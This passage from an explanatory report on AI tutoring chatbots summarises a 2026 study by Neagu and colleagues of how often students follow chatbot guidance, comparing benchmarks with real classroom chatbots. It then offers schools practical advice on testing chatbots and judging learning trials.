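Audits and ratings usually start from the chatbot's replies, but Neagu and colleagues also looked at what students did with them. Their study, published in June 2026, reports on 9,490 conversations in nine collections, although its counts for the individual collections add up to 9,098. Four collections were benchmarks, which developers use to train tutoring chatbots or test how well they guide students. The other five came from chatbots that real students had used for their studies.

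A language model gave each turn of each conversation two scores. The first, from 1 to 5, measured how much the chatbot guided the student with questions and hints. The second, called *uptake*, ranged from −1, when the student ignored the guidance and steered the conversation elsewhere, to +1, when the student followed it.

| Conversations | Average uptake in each collection |
|---|---|
| Four benchmarks | 0.59 to 0.80 |
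| Three chatbots designed to guide students | 0.30 to 0.68 |
| Two chatbots without such a design | −0.07 to −0.02 |

The highest figure for a real chatbot, 0.68, came from Khan Academy conversations chosen to show effective use. The other two chatbots designed to guide students averaged 0.30 and 0.36, well below every benchmark.

In the Newton unit, a chatbot might ask which forces act on the book. A simulated student in a benchmark would name gravity and the push from the table, but a real student might type "is it 20 or not". A chatbot that teaches well only when students answer its questions could therefore score highly on the benchmark and achieve little in class. The low use of Khanmigo in Tennessee is consistent with this.

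Average uptake was 0.76 in one benchmark of real students talking to human tutors, so the difference isn't simply between real and simulated students. Neagu and colleagues suggest that students feel some obligation to answer a person but can ignore a chatbot without seeming rude. A better set of questions may therefore not be enough to make students follow a chatbot's guidance.

Among the real chatbots, conversations with more guidance tended to have more uptake, with correlations of 0.35 for chatbots designed to guide students and 0.31 for the others. This doesn't show that guidance increases uptake, because a student's response can also change how much guidance the chatbot gives. In one conversation, the chatbot kept giving hints until the student refused to continue that way and demanded the answer, which it then revealed.

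The scores are approximate. Two people reviewed 282 conversations and on average agreed with the model's uptake score in 79% of them. They often couldn't tell a student who followed the guidance from one who also added an observation, so small differences between collections mean little.

Low uptake isn't always bad for learning. In one example from Neagu and colleagues, a chatbot asked a student to write down the quadratic formula, and the student asked whether a different method would work. That turn got an uptake score of −0.5, although a thinking-first teacher would probably be pleased with the question. An effort-first teacher would want to distinguish the question from a demand for the answer, but neither teacher could do that from the uptake score alone.

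Schools can make their own tests more realistic by including students who give one-word answers, change the subject or ask for the solution. They should judge the chatbot partly on how it responds to these students. If a student has already tried the lift problem several times, explaining it may be better than asking another question. If the student has tried nothing, the chatbot could ask for a first attempt.

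### Measuring what students learn from a tool

Researchers need a trial with a comparison group to show that students learned anything, because audits and ratings cannot show this. Researchers with different views would look for different results. An accuracy-first researcher would count how many students still believed the third-law explanation at the end. A thinking-first researcher would ask students to find and repair a planted mistake under supervision. An effort-first researcher would give students the fairground question some weeks later.

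One trial could include all three measures, and they might favour different tools. Suppose 10% of the students who used tool A still believe the third-law explanation, compared with 15% of those who used tool B. Three weeks later, 40% of tool A's students and 55% of tool B's solve the fairground problem. If researchers measured only one of these outcomes, the tool they recommended would depend on which one they chose.

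Most schools have too few students to run such a trial, but they can check which outcome a published trial measured before relying on it. A school that wants students to apply Newton's laws in new situations should give little weight to a trial that counted only practice problems solved with the chatbot's help.
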